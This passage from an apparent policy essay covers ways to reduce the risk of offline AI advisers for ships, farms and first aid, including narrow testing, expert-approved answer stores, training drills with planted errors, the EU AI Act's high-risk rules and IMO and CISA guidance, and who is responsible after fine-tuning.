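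Human review of the model's reply before the user sees it works for questions that can wait, such as those about a draft stowage plan or next week's spraying. It is too slow for someone who has to stop heavy bleeding in the next few minutes.

### When no reviewer is available

The strongest objection to human review is that the people who most need an offline adviser are alone and have no connection. If an expert could approve each answer, these people could ask the expert directly. No proposal fully solves this problem, but several reduce the risk.

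A developer could limit the adviser to a narrow subject so that it can be tested thoroughly. Nobody could write every question a first-aider might ask, but the Dangerous Goods List has just over 3,000 entries, so a developer could test the model on the stowage category of every one. With those correct answers on file, however, the software could display the entry itself and use the model only to identify which cargo the officer means. The software would still have to confirm the cargo with the officer, since the model might pick acetone when the officer meant acetylene.

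The software could also show only expert-approved answers, using a collection like Ghana's stored on the phone. The model would interpret the question but write none of the advice. Any remaining danger would come mainly from a poor match or an outdated answer. For example, approved advice to press on a wound could go to someone who has already tried it. Before showing an answer, the app could prompt the user for the few facts that change the treatment, as the Ghanaian software requires a match on crop, pest and growth stage. A user with an unusual problem would get no answer, which is safer than a false one but may leave a patient without help.

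Printed procedures need no battery and can't generate a made-up step. They also keep C, the burden of a check, low for an officer who knows where to look. They are slow to search, and someone has to replace them when the rules change, but the document store behind an offline model also needs updating.

People who are offline can sometimes still reach someone for help. A ship may have voice radio when its data link is down, and the adviser could include instructions on when to use it. The Ghanaian app has a button that calls the assigned officer, and 34 of 36 farmers agreed that it was useful for urgent problems. An adviser for remote places could list the questions for which the user should call first and read the model's answer only if nobody responds.

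Training can prepare people for the cases in which they have only the machine. Tsipursky, in *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, proposed in November 2026 that ships' officers practise with advice that may be wrong. In the suggested exercise, an AI watchkeeping tool gives a reassuring summary of the situation around the ship, and the instructor then supplies a conflicting observation from another source. The instructor looks for four things:

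- whether the trainee can state exactly what the summary claims
- which observations would confirm or contradict it
- what remains unknown
- when the team should call the officer or master who has authority to decide

In a cargo version, an instructor could give a trainee the wrong advice that acetylene may go under deck and see whether the trainee checks the Code. Tsipursky reports no trial of such drills. The evidence on training in general is mixed. The physicians in Pakistan did worse with wrong advice despite a 20-hour course, whereas coaching at Penda Health's clinics made clinicians more likely to act on useful warnings. A shipping company could test the drills by giving them to half its officers and later counting how many in each half follow a planted error in a simulator.

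### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its main safety duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set new starting dates of 2 December 2027 for systems on a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the law firm Cooley says the first delay was mainly because technical standards were not ready. A system already in use on those dates generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems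 for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Most purely advisory tools for ships and farms seem to fall outside the high-risk class. According to Mondaq (2026), the list of sensitive uses includes biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The infrastructure entry lists digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. It does not list shipping or farming.

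The other way for AI to be classed as high-risk is through product law. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that the law must require an outside body to assess the product. An AI component counts as a safety component if its maker intends it to reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The July amendment excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

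The European Commission counts incorrect outputs as a kind of failure. In its example, an AI system that makes a household gas appliance more efficient is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire, even though saving energy is not a safety purpose. This applies only if the system is part of a regulated product or its maker intends it to be. An adviser built into a yacht's controls might therefore count as a safety component, but the same model on a laptop in the cabin would not, even if it gave the same dangerous answer. It is less clear whether a first-aid adviser would count, because software for diagnosing or treating patients can be a medical device, and medical devices are on the list of regulated products.

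Organisations still have some duties when an adviser falls outside the high-risk class. Since 2 August 2026, new chatbots have had to make clear that the user is dealing with AI. Organisations must also take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI, though the amended Act does not require them to guarantee any particular level. Neither duty requires the advice to be accurate, so a company could meet both even if its adviser got most stowage categories wrong.

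### Shipping rules and industrial guidance

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July as a voluntary instrument, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026). The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship, even when not on board. The code does not appear to cover a chatbot that tells a crew member where to put a container, because the chatbot controls nothing.

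Other maritime rules govern the crew's actions, whatever advice they receive. An officer who gets a wrong version of the IMDG Code's stowage requirements from a model must still meet the actual requirements. Rule 5 of the collision regulations requires a proper lookout by sight, hearing and all other appropriate means, and Tsipursky points out that a summary on a screen does not relieve the crew of that duty.

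New rules may come closer to covering advisory tools. DNV's *IMO III 12* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an IMO sub-committee began revising its guidelines on the International Safety Management Code, which governs how companies run ships safely. The IMO is also reviewing its training standards because of automation and other changes. A 2026 document from the Council of the EU describes an urgent need for standards for AI with a safety function in ships' navigation and communication equipment, though these would still not cover a separate AI tool that gives advice on cargo.

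Nine security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* in December 2025. This voluntary guidance covers equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, such as those in a power station or water plant. In it, the two lead agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems.

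A worker who has no other source and follows whatever the model says has in practice left the decision to it, even if the tool only answers questions and formally decides nothing. Most of the laptop users in Lit and colleagues' experiment left a decision to the model at least once.

Some of the guidance would also apply to an AI adviser that isn't connected to machinery. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend putting AI suggestions through an organisation's existing procedure for approving changes. On a ship, the model's suggestion would enter the stowage plan as a proposal that an officer must check against the Code. The agencies also advise training staff to verify AI output with other instruments or their own senses, keeping up manual skills, and setting a level of performance below which the organisation goes back to working without AI. A single wrong stowage category in a monthly sample could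 be enough reason to suspend a cargo-advice model.

### Responsibility after fine-tuning

A company that turns a general model into a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties for that system under the AI Act from the original provider. The amended Act requires the original provider to help by supplying technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This requirement does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. A company that ignored such a condition could therefore have to meet the provider's duties without any right to that help.

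The Act also requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts. It exempts most free and open-source components but not general-purpose AI models, which developers of advisers usually download.

Outside the high-risk class, these provisions don't settle who is responsible for a wrong answer. Ordinary duties still apply, such as an employer's duty to provide safe procedures and a master's responsibility for the ship. The publisher of the original weights can't test a fine-tuned model it has never seen, and a crew can't inspect the training examples. The organisation that did the fine-tuning has both the examples and the finished model, so it is best placed to run the release tests, keep the records and withdraw the model when an answer proves dangerous.
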